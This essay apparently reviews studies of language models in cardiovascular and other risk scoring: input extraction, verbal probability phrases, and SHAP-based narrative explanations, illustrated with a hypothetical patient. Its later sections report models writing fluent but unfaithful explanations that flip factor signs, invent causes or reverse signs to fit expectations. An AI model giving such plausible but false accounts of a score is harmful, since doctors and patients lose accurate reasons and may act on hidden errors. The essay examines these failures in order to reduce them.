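Ten of the eleven models underestimated patients' risk category more often than they overestimated it, which could delay treatment. Some models also gave categories that didn't match their own percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched in only 15 of 40 answers. The prompt deliberately left out the formula and thresholds, so the test partly measured recall, and a model given the formula should do better. Smoking status was the least reliably extracted of the six SCORE2 inputs in this test, so the mistake about Ruth is realistic.

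The same pattern appears in real hospital documents. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three scores, using letters and reports from 255 heart patients in Germany. Working alone, the models reached an average agreement of 0.32 with a panel of cardiologists. A pipeline in which they only extracted the inputs reached 0.78. The scores recorded by the treating doctors reached 0.31, though those reflect busy routine practice rather than what doctors can do with time and a calculator.

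When a score was a simple sum of points, the models usually added correctly. But for EuroSCORE II, which uses a regression formula, five of the six models gave a final number that matched their own listed inputs in at most 16% of cases.

### Errors that a calculator cannot fix

Roeschl and colleagues also tried a version in which the models looked up passages from the medical literature before extracting the inputs, and code calculated the score. Agreement was only 0.39, so calculating the score correctly was not enough. The successful pipeline also had expert instructions that defined each input and explained how to recognise it in a report.

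Those definitions matter because a patient can have a condition without meeting the score's criterion for it. HAS-BLED, which estimates bleeding risk, gives a point for hypertension only if systolic blood pressure is above 160. Models working alone often gave the point to patients with well-controlled hypertension. A range check can't catch this error because yes and no are both valid entries.

The expert instructions required the models to infer diabetes from a blood test even when no letter mentioned the diagnosis, so the diabetes input may no longer match the one used to build the original score. The study compared scores with the cardiologists' reading of the records, not with later strokes or deaths, so it can't show whether the pipeline's scores are better calibrated.

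Small error rates also add up across fields. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, used an 8-billion-parameter model to extract inputs for calculators that GPT-5.5 had written in advance. The small model got 97.47% of fields right, but only 86.73% of final answers were correct. The calculators need an average of about six fields, so if errors were independent, roughly 14% of cases would contain at least one wrong field. The calculators still improved accuracy, since the small model got only 69.46% of answers right when it produced them itself.

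Of the 146 wrong answers, the researchers traced 80 to errors in extracting inputs from the patient's note. One patient's note mentioned atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but did not list high cholesterol as a diagnosis. The model entered "no" for high cholesterol, so his HEART score, which is used for chest pain, came out as 4 instead of 5.

The other 66 errors came from the calculators. In one case, GPT-5.5's code searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter word inside the longer one and converted the wrong drug, giving a dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Because the code is deterministic, it repeats such an error whenever it gets the same input. Zhong and colleagues had checked each calculator on eight random examples, which is too few to test every branch of the code.

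Sometimes the record lacks the information needed for the score. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* tested 17 models on real diagnosis lists from 200 patients. The models rarely made arithmetic errors, but 22–32% of their disagreements with the experts came from lists too incomplete for any classification. A system then has to ask someone, leave the score blank or guess. Zhong and colleagues instructed their model to enter "false" for any yes-or-no criterion absent from the notes. That is often sensible, but when the criterion is a risk factor, a gap in the notes lowers the score.

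### What the benchmark scores are worth

Performance drops further when nobody tells the model which calculator to use. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models loosely worded clinical questions and access to a patient database, a search engine and a tool for running code. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose 67% of the required calculators and found 71% of the required data, but only 34% of its numerical results were right. GPT-5 ran code an average of only 0.06 times per task. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

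RiskAgent, the system in which one small model chooses among 387 tools, looks much stronger on its own benchmark. Liu and colleagues report that it scored 76.33% on questions with a numerical answer, compared with 58.77% for OpenAI's o1 and 38.39% for GPT-4o. But the questions were multiple choice, the answers came from the calculators, and the models it was compared with are now old. On MedCalc-Bench, the benchmark that Krohn-Grimberghe examined, the small version of RiskAgent scored only 27.32%. According to Krohn-Grimberghe, a version built on GPT-4o scored 67.71%, so access to good tools didn't make up for using a model that was weak at reading.

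Older MedCalc-Bench scores also need caution. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, concluded that at least 27% of the original test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. GPT-4 had extracted the inputs used to calculate those answers, so the benchmark contained the same kind of errors it was meant to detect. Marking models against the original answers understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points.

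Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code. One misspelt field name removed the liver disease points from every patient who should have had them, so the benchmark marked correct scores for those patients as wrong. Giving a mid-range model the formula raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 81.5%, which suggests that much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty was in remembering formulas. Krohn-Grimberghe estimated that 95–97% accuracy was achievable with the formula supplied and GPT-5.2 attempting the remaining failures.

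## What is lost when a probability is put into words?

Suppose the chatbot in Ruth's clinic gets every input right, the equations return 9%, and the chatbot tells the doctor that a cardiovascular event is "very unlikely". The same phrase could describe many other numbers, so the doctor can't work back to 9%. The phrase may also be a poor description of 9%, and Ruth may take it to mean a different number. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others.

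### Many numbers, one phrase

Some organisations publish fixed vocabularies for probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very unlikely" for anything below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for anything below 1%. On that scale, 3% and 9% are both "very unlikely", although only 9% is above the 7.5% threshold for blood pressure tablets. The statin thresholds of 3% and 5% are also below 10%, so a doctor given only the phrase "very unlikely" could not apply any of the three thresholds, even if the chatbot had used the IPCC scale correctly.

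Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 3% risk and half have a 9% risk, but the doctor sees only "very unlikely" for all of them. The doctor's best estimate for each patient is then 6%. If the treatment threshold is between 6% and 9%, a doctor who acted on that estimate would treat nobody, including the patients whose 9% risk qualifies them for treatment.

Other vocabularies divide the scale differently. The American intelligence standard uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of 5–20% (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). The European Commission's guideline for medicine leaflets uses "common" for side effects that affect 1–10% of patients. A 9% risk is "very unlikely" in a climate report and "common" in a medicine leaflet.

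### How well language models choose the phrase

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine language models choose suitable phrases for a risk model's output. The researchers simulated 100 predictions from a risk model, each a spread of possible probabilities in the form of a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1. Each curve peaked at one of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. Its width was set by one of ten hypothetical sample sizes from 50 to 950, with larger samples giving narrower curves.

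The researchers drew 100 numbers from each curve and put them in a prompt. The language model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood of the event, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty of the prediction, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The prompts presented the numbers as predictions about floods, cancer, severe drug allergy, gambling, restaurants or sightings of the northern lights. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

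The paper's main measure, which it calls "calibration", tests whether a model uses its phrases in a consistent order. It doesn't compare predictions with outcomes, as calibration usually does, because the predictions were simulated and had no outcomes. The measure takes pairs of predictions that got different phrases and counts how often the one with the stronger phrase had the higher probability. It then lowers the result if the model left some of the seven phrases unused. A model that used "likely" for 25% and "virtually certain" for 75% could still get a perfect score if it used all seven phrases in the right order.

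| Model | Order of likelihood phrases | Order of uncertainty phrases | Same likelihood phrase on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
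| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

Choosing at random among all seven phrases would score about 0.5 for order, and using only two phrases in perfect order would score 0.36. GPT-5.4 did very well on likelihood, moving up one phrase at a time as the probability rose. DeepSeek-R1-7B nearly always repeated its answer but ordered the phrases worse than any other model, so asking it the same question twice would not reveal the problem. Context also changed some models' choices, but models did not do consistently better or worse on high-stakes subjects than on trivial ones.

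All nine models scored poorly on uncertainty, using middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Some of this is due to the scoring method. The researchers ranked the predictions by sample size, but the visible spread of the numbers also depends on the probability. The study's formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points for a prediction at 5% with a sample size of 50, and 4.0 for one at 55% with a sample size of 150. A model that judged by the spread would call the 5% prediction more certain and lose marks. When the researchers scored by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

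Even the widest curve had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so "completely uncertain" would have been an odd description of any of these predictions. Yet models scored lower for never using it. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence of a real failing than they appear, though 0.57 is still not reassuring.

To test whether the models had struggled to summarise 100 raw numbers, the researchers gave them each curve's peak and sample size directly. No model improved, and several of the smaller ones got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in turning a known number into a phrase. This is convincing for likelihood but less so for uncertainty, because nobody had told the models which phrase should go with a sample size of, say, 350.

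The researchers separately checked whether the likelihood phrases matched expert usage by comparing each choice with the midpoint of a published range for that phrase, such as the IPCC's. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and seven of the other eight models by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate the likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only about one point. An average error of 8 points is small on a scale from 5% to 95%, but almost as large as Ruth's entire risk. The two lowest probabilities in the test were 5% and 15%, so the study can't show whether any model would distinguish 3% from 9%.

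Real risk models may also produce less tidy predictions than these simulations, and real chatbots write paragraphs that can include the number. Forcing models to choose from a list also affects their scores. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79 when the list had five likelihood phrases instead of seven. Most of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results apply more to models of the size used in the appendicitis study than to the best current ones.

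People also find it hard to match words to probabilities. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, participants matched frequencies to the five official European words for how often side effects occur. Depending on the frequency, between 24% and 56% chose the official word. For a side effect that occurs in 1 in 200 patients, which is officially "uncommon", 45% chose "common".

### How readers interpret the phrase

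Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how the public understands such words. These are three of them, with the official European meaning where there is one:

| Word | Official meaning | Average interpretation | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 0–80% |
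| Unlikely | none | 18% | 0–85% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 10–100% |

If the chatbot called Ruth's event "unlikely", the average reader would think her risk was about twice as high as it is. The variation between readers matters more than the average, because one patient can take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another takes "common" to mean. In two large surveys, about 70% of participants gave a number outside the official range for the word they had read.

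Professional training doesn't seem to solve this. Wintle's team cite research on weather forecasters, who learn set numbers for set phrases but still vary as much as other people when the context changes. Doctors often use words anyway. One survey in the review found that family doctors used numbers or graphs to describe cardiovascular risk in only 27% of visits, so a chatbot that writes "somewhat raised" is following ordinary medical practice. But in 10 of the 12 groups of patients that researchers asked, a majority wanted numbers, alone or with words.

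Ruth could ask a chatbot what the doctor's word means, but the answer would depend on which chatbot she used. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) put such questions to four chatbots in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*. When required to give a number for "common", Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 16.5% and Gemini 2.0 averaged 65.5%, both above the official limit of 10%. When not required to, ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its answers. The chatbots were also less likely to give a number when the question sounded anxious or the illness was serious, which is when a patient may most want one. These models are now old, but their age probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch with official definitions, because they were reproducing the way most people use the words.

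Newer models match ordinary usage fairly well. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions of probability. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The researchers also had each model turn a number into a phrase and then, in a separate query, turn the phrase back into a number. Leading models did this coherently, while a few others did no better than chance. If one language model writes a summary and another later reads it to fill in a form, a 9% risk could come back as 20%, though nobody changed the original score.

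### Relative risks and reversed wording

A sentence can contain a correct number and still leave out the risk score. Suppose tablets cut cardiovascular risk by a quarter. Ruth's risk would fall from 9% to 6.75%, which means about two events prevented per 100 people like her. The risk of a patient at 3% would fall to 2.25%, which means less than one event prevented per 100. "Tablets lower your risk by 25%" is true for both patients, but neither could work out from it how much she would benefit.

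Relative figures also make treatment look better. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* cites evidence that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as halving the risk of death than one described as lowering it from 2% to 1%, although the effect is the same. In *Communicating Absolute Fracture Risk Reduction and the Acceptance of Treatment for Osteoporosis*, 23.7% of participants turned down a treatment they had previously accepted once they saw its benefit in absolute terms. Those who declined had a lower fracture risk than those who accepted, so they seem to have responded to the size of the benefit and not just to being asked twice.

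Language models can judge the same probability differently depending on how it is worded. "A 9% chance of an event" and "a 91% chance of no event" describe the same risk. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested pairs like this and found that models rated the risk higher when the wording described the bad outcome. Their answers changed category in roughly a third of matched comparisons, and in 22.83% when the prompt was designed to make them robust to framing. Giving a model more facts about the case doesn't reliably help. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), extra facts brought the difference between the two wordings within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of information. That paper also cites a finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are largely insensitive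 to this kind of framing, so the choice of model may matter more than the prompt.

### Missing years and margins of error

Ruth's 9% is her risk over ten years. If the chatbot leaves out the period, she might think 9% is her risk for this year. A 9% risk every year would add up to about 61% over ten years, while a ten-year risk of 9% is a little under 1% a year if it is spread evenly. In the interviews reported in *A qualitative exploration of clinicians' strategies to communicate risks to patients*, clinicians also did not consistently state the period, and none reported using confidence intervals. Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbots leave out the period or the confidence interval.

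A margin of error is harder to supply than a time period. Ruth's chatbot receives only the number 0.09, so if she asks how certain it is, the chatbot may make something up. A confidence interval would help, but the usual kind covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients in the original data. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) reports on 59,400 models trained to diagnose ovarian cancer, with variations in the sample, the modelling choices, and how clinicians measured the inputs or which population they came from. Larger samples considerably reduced the uncertainty due to sampling, but the differences due to modelling, measurement and population remained large, even among models that performed well overall. Telling Ruth "We are highly certain that your risk is 9%" would therefore be misleading even if the confidence interval were narrow.

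### Copying the number by code

Developers can avoid several of these losses by having ordinary code, rather than the language model, write the number. The code inserts the score into a fixed sentence, such as "Of 100 people with your results, about 9 will have a cardiovascular event within ten years; doctors offer tablets when the risk is 7.5% or higher." It also compares the score with the threshold and takes any accompanying phrase from a fixed table. The language model writes only the surrounding text. This design is stricter than Imrie and colleagues' system, in which GPT-4 passed the score on to the user.

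Readers need to see the number in the sentence itself. Wintle's team showed 924 people statements from intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When participants saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official range in brackets after the phrase raised the overlap to 66%, but putting it behind a link or in a pop-up did little to raise it. If a clinic shows "somewhat raised" on the screen and keeps the 9% figure one click away, many readers will probably never see the figure.

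Adding words to a number may do harm, even though adding a number to words helps. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 339 participants in which adding official words to numerical ranges raised people's estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, significantly for four of them. Peter Knapp, who led the trial, points out in the University of York's *Judging the risk of medicine* (2015) that it was a single study of one medicine with participants recruited online. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* found two studies that compared the combination with numbers alone, one with mixed results and one with no effect.

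The words used in these trials may be part of the problem, since few people would call a 2% risk "common". A phrase closer to everyday usage might cause less harm, but until someone tests one with patients, it is safer to show the number, the period it covers and the threshold, without an adjective.

Even a number on its own doesn't guarantee understanding. *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* reports a trial in which 120 people taking statins read either that constipation was a "common" side effect or that it affected 2.5% of patients. According to Yang and Wang's review, those who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, while those who read 2.5% still estimated it at 8.1%. Patients may also remember a figure correctly without knowing what to make of it, a difficulty that *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*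 (2026) describes among users of personalised risk calculators. Wording such as "9 out of 100 people like you" is easier to understand than a percentage, according to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, and a picture of 100 figures with nine shaded helps further, including for people who are poor with numbers.

Copying also does not correct a score calculated from a wrong input. The code controls only the sentence it writes, so the chatbot could still follow a correct 9% and 7.5% with advice to try six months of diet and exercise first.

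## Does the written explanation give the risk model's actual reasons?

Suppose ordinary code copies Ruth's 9% onto the screen correctly, and her doctor asks the chatbot why the figure is above the threshold. The chatbot answers that blood pressure is the main cause. A cardiologist might well agree, but the doctor asked why the equations gave 9%, and another input may have contributed more to that result.

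Explaining a risk score usually takes two steps. SHAP calculates how much each input raised or lowered the score, and a language model turns those numbers into a short written account, which researchers call a narrative. The doctor gets the risk model's actual reasons only if three conditions hold, any of which can fail on its own: SHAP's numbers describe the risk model correctly, the narrative matches those numbers, and the score SHAP explained is the one the doctor acts on.

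### How SHAP divides up a score

A hypothetical risk model uses only age, blood pressure and smoking status, and its average prediction across all patients is 5%. The chatbot enters Ruth as a non-smoker, although she stopped smoking only in spring, and the model gives her a 9% risk. Her score is 4 percentage points above the average, and SHAP divides that difference among the three inputs.

SHAP does this by revealing Ruth's facts to the model one at a time. While a fact is hidden, SHAP averages the model's predictions over the values that other patients have. Revealing her age first raises the prediction from 5% to 8%. Her blood pressure then raises it to 10.5%, and her smoking status lowers it to 9%. The size of each step depends on the order, because blood pressure matters more in this model when the patient is older, so SHAP averages each fact's step over every possible order.

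| Order in which SHAP reveals the facts | Age | Blood pressure | Non-smoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, blood pressure, smoking | +3.0 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| Age, smoking, blood pressure | +3.0 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Blood pressure, age, smoking | +4.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 |
| Blood pressure, smoking, age | +4.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Smoking, age, blood pressure | +2.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Smoking, blood pressure, age | +4.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
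| **Average (the SHAP value)** | **+3.5** | **+1.5** | **−1.0** |

The SHAP values and the average prediction always add up to the score: 5 + 3.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 9. In this model, Ruth's age is the main reason for her 9% score, so the chatbot's answer is wrong.

### When the SHAP values mislead

An explanation's numbers can add up correctly and still describe the model poorly. Suppose another invented model gives 10% to everyone with diabetes, whether or not they smoke. Among people without diabetes, it gives smokers 12% and non-smokers 4%. The four groups are the same size, so the average prediction is 9%. For a smoker with diabetes, SHAP assigns 0 points to diabetes and +1 to smoking, even though her score would still be 10% if she had never smoked.

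Diabetes gets zero because revealing it first raises the prediction from 9% to 10%, while revealing it after smoking lowers the prediction from 11% to 10%, and the two changes cancel out. The 11% is an average that includes smokers without diabetes, whose scores are irrelevant to hers. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the general problem to SHAP's averaging over regions of the data that don't matter to the prediction, which a model's designer can use to manipulate the values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an input irrelevant to the prediction has the largest SHAP value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends such examples to models with continuous inputs and outputs.

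A defender of SHAP could reply that it only measures how much learning a fact changes the expected prediction. The counterexamples are also purpose-built, so they don't show how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary risk models. But a patient who hears that smoking raised her score will probably expect quitting to lower it. Someone has to change the input and run the model again to find out whether it would.

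SHAP values also depend on which other inputs the developers included. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) notes that adding a closely correlated input changes them. If Ruth's model used two blood pressure readings instead of one, the importance now assigned to the single reading would probably be split between them, so each would look less important.

### Checking a narrative against the SHAP values

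Most studies of narratives assume that the SHAP values are right and check only whether the text matches them. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) sets out the method that later studies have adapted. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the SHAP values. For each factor, it records its rank in importance according to the narrative, its sign (whether it raises or lowers the prediction) and the patient's value, if the narrative gives one. Code then compares these records with the SHAP table.

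Suppose the chatbot writes: "Ruth's blood pressure of 134 is the main reason for her raised risk. Her smoking status adds to it, and so does the stress of her job."

| Factor | SHAP table | Narrative | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 61 | 1st, raises | Absent | Omits the main factor |
| Blood pressure, 134 | 2nd, raises | 1st, raises, 134 | Wrong rank |
| Smoking status, non-smoker | 3rd, lowers | 2nd, raises | Wrong rank, flipped sign |
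| Job stress | Not in the model | 3rd, raises | Invented cause |

Of the two real factors in the narrative, one has the right sign and neither has the right rank. The only value, 134, is correct, so value accuracy is 100%. None of these three measures detects the missing age or the invented job stress, because the 2024 formula scores only factors that appear in both the narrative and the model. A separate coverage measure can detect the missing age. The narrative mentions factors that account for 2.5 of the 6 points of upward and downward movement, so its coverage is 42%. Adding "and her age" would raise coverage to 100% without correcting the flipped sign or removing the invented cause.

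Smoking may have raised Ruth's actual risk, since she smoked until spring, but the smoking entry lowered her score. The sentence about smoking is therefore false as an explanation of the score, and it hides the chatbot's earlier mistake. A faithful explanation would have shown the doctor that the model treated Ruth as a non-smoker, and the doctor could have corrected the entry.

This method works only if the second language model reads accurately. Ichmoukhamedov's group had GPT-4o read 60 narratives written from scrambled SHAP tables, and it found an error in every one. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that the researchers had written. Seven of those were wrong or ambiguous, so it wrongly flagged one of the 53 sound narratives. However, scrambling a table can create several errors, and finding one of several is easier than noticing a single flipped sign.

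### How often the reasons are wrong

The 2024 language models seemed to do well on this test. They gave the right sign for at least 96% of factors, about as often as the human writers. GPT-4o also got the rank right about as often as people did, but the other three models got it right only 82–91% of the time, compared with 94–97% for people.

A larger and more recent study found bigger differences between models. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained risk models on four datasets about credit, employment, school and law school. From each dataset they took 100 people whose predictions led to an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. Five language models then explained each decision using the three largest SHAP values.

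| Language model | Main factors mentioned | Right value | Right sign | Right rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 99.6% | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 94.3% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.0% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

GPT-4o-mini mentioned nearly all the main factors but gave the wrong sign for more than a quarter of them, so mentioning the main factors is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Stating the predicted probability correctly is also poor evidence, because four of the five models did so in every narrative and the fifth did so on three of the four datasets.

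The best model's 98.6% applies to single factors, so if its errors were independent, about one narrative in 25 would contain a wrong sign. Newer models would probably do better, but an institution that wants to keep personal data on its own computers may have to use a small model like Ministral.

The researchers used another company's language model to extract the factors from the narratives and checked its extractions for 100 narratives by hand. The extractions were entirely correct for 94 of them. The researchers also verified the extractions behind every significant difference they report.

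### Plausible falsehoods

When the language model got a factor's sign wrong, 86% of the time it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods". In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, even though that sounds wrong. GPT-4o-mini never correctly described this factor or two similar ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80–94% of the time.

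Ichmoukhamedov's group had already seen this pattern when they gave language models tables of SHAP values with every sign reversed. In such a table, scoring goals could appear to hurt a football team's chances of an award. A model that copied the table would have matched the true signs only about 4% of the time. The models matched them 15–31% of the time, depending on the model, apparently because their prior assumptions sometimes overrode the table.

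In that experiment the expectations happened to be right. But risk models also contain real effects that look wrong, such as the missing blood count that can suggest a healthy child. Doctors most need to hear about these effects, because they are either informative or signs of a fault in the model. If a language model changes them to match expectations, its explanation hides them from the doctor.

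A language model may also invent a reason when the table contains none. In the school data, the threshold for compulsory remedial classes was a 10% predicted chance of failing, so some students crossed it even though all three of their main factors lowered the prediction. The accurate explanation was that the threshold was low, but Ministral and Mistral Large wrote to some students with no failed classes that their record showed past difficulties. GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts, writing to employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

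### Errors that affect some groups more than others

A language model's plausible but false explanations can be wrong more often for one group than another, even when the model ignores group membership. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases. This level of experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%). As a result, GPT-4o-mini correctly stated whether the most important factor counted for or against the employee for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

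To find the source of such gaps, the researchers changed only the stated age. Describing young employees as older barely changed how often the sign was right (34% before, 32% after), so the gaps came from the work history, not the stated age. Hiding age and sex from the language model therefore can't fix these errors. GPT-4o-mini also misstated job offers more often with the protected attributes hidden (20 of 38 cases) than with them visible (6).

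Other differences did come from the labels. The risk models never used sex, race, age or health, and the language models' prompts included this information. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health in 27.9% of narratives for students in poorer health and 1.8% of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health had affected the outcome, so a student could read that illness counted against them when it didn't. Adding a "bad health" label to healthier students' profiles raised the share of narratives mentioning health from 2% to 44%.

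Even a true statement can make explanations differ by race. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no role. The narratives were limited to 250 words, so this assurance left less room for other content. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 14.7% of the secondary factors when the model was given their race and 28.0% when it was not.

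When the protected attributes were hidden, the two most faithful models showed no significant differences between groups. This is encouraging, but with 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences.

### From a contribution to a cause

Narratives usually go further than the SHAP table and explain why a factor matters. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* discusses a model that rates jobseekers aged 56 or over as more likely to stay unemployed. Being in that age group raises the model's score, but this doesn't establish that age causes long unemployment. People tend to read "because she is over 56" as a statement about the labour market.

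The same confusion could mislead Ruth about treatment. In the three-input model, knowing her blood pressure raises her estimated risk by 1.5 points, but tablets wouldn't necessarily lower her risk by that much. Estimating their benefit requires trials of the tablets.

Some of these causal claims are deliberate. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their language models to suggest why each factor might have had its effect, because this makes a narrative easier to follow. Comparing the narrative with the SHAP table can't check these suggestions, so the researchers tried perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 statements to be unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them. But when language models wrote narratives from the reversed tables, they gave fluent reasons for the false effects, and perplexity did not rise consistently. For two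 of the four models, it fell.

### What readers' preferences show

There is still a good case for narratives. A rejected loan applicant can do little with a chart that shows "+0.135" beside "loan duration", but most people can understand that they asked for 48 months when approved applicants averaged about 18. Van den Bulck's team cite earlier work in which both lay readers and experts found narratives easier to understand than SHAP output and preferred them. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of some high-risk decisions, which a chart they can't read would hardly provide.

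But Ichmoukhamedov's group point out that the existing reader surveys did not test faithfulness. A reader who sees only the narrative cannot detect a flipped sign, and a plausible but false narrative may well read better than an accurate one.

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, show how a high overall rating can conceal this. NEURON predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in intensive care or later in the same hospital stay. An open model with 14 billion parameters then writes a narrative from the SHAP values, the patient's notes, medical terminology and a list of clinical thresholds. Another language model rated the narratives, and plain-text versions of the SHAP values, from 0 to 1:

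| Rating | SHAP values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.56 | 0.81 |

Almost all of the narratives' advantage comes from plausibility, usefulness and sense-making, and the two formats are nearly tied on faithfulness. The faithfulness ratings are also doubtful, because the plain text only restated SHAP values but scored lower than it should have if the rater was measuring agreement with SHAP. Small changes in the values between runs may explain part of the shortfall. No clinicians took part in the rating.

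NEURON's narratives also covered 94% of the total size of the SHAP values. That calculation left out the model's embeddings, 32 numbers that summarise a patient's diagnoses but have no everyday names. Adding them raised the AUROC of one version from 0.73 to 0.75, so a narrative can have full coverage and still omit something that helped produce the score. NEURON scored 72% on a stricter measure, adapted from *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), which requires the narrative to give each factor's name, value and direction. Zytek and colleagues found it hard to get a language model to grade narratives well in complex domains, which surely include intensive care.

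### Templates and critics

The most reliable remedy is to have code write the factual part. For Ruth, a template could produce: "The model's average estimate is 5%. Your age (61) raised it by 3.5 points and your blood pressure (134) by 1.5. Being recorded as a non-smoker lowered it by 1 point, giving 9%." The template can't flip a sign or invent a factor, and it lets the doctor see the smoking entry, which is wrong.

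NEURON uses code in this way to write the sections that list the main factors and the patient's values, and uses a language model to write the concluding interpretation. The language model added outside information despite strict rules in the prompt. A smaller model that the researchers tried sometimes reported that patients were receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine when they were not. Readers may well pay more attention to the interpretation than to the code-generated sections.

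Another remedy is to have the language model revise its text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) describes a system in which a narrator writes the text and an evaluator extracts each factor's rank, sign and value and compares them with the SHAP table. In some versions, a critic also writes instructions for correcting the errors. About 30 of the 100 initial narratives, which covered four factors each, contained an error. Two rounds of revision reduced this to 3 in the best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role and had no critic.

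Weaker models generally needed the critic's explicit instructions, and instructions generated by simple rules were about as good as those written by a language model. Results were worse with eight factors than with four. For example, GPT-5's final rank accuracy was 97% with four factors and 83% with eight.

Adding a critic for style, called a "coherence agent", undid most of the improvement. The agent suggested smoother transitions, but it also grouped the favourable factors together, which changed how important they seemed, and sometimes proposed reversing a sign to fit common sense. After two rounds with this agent, 25 to 28 of the 100 narratives were still unfaithful, and rank accuracy was lower than at the start. This is fairly direct evidence that improving an explanation's style can reduce its accuracy.

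The fall from 30 errors to 3 may overstate the improvement, because the evaluator that guided the revisions also counted the remaining errors. A mistake it missed would neither prompt a correction nor appear in the final count. He and Martens checked its false alarms by hand, but not its misses, and relied on the 2024 test for reassurance. Many of the false alarms came from words such as "slightly" and "minor", which leave the order of importance unclear, presumably to patients as well.

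### When the language model has changed the score

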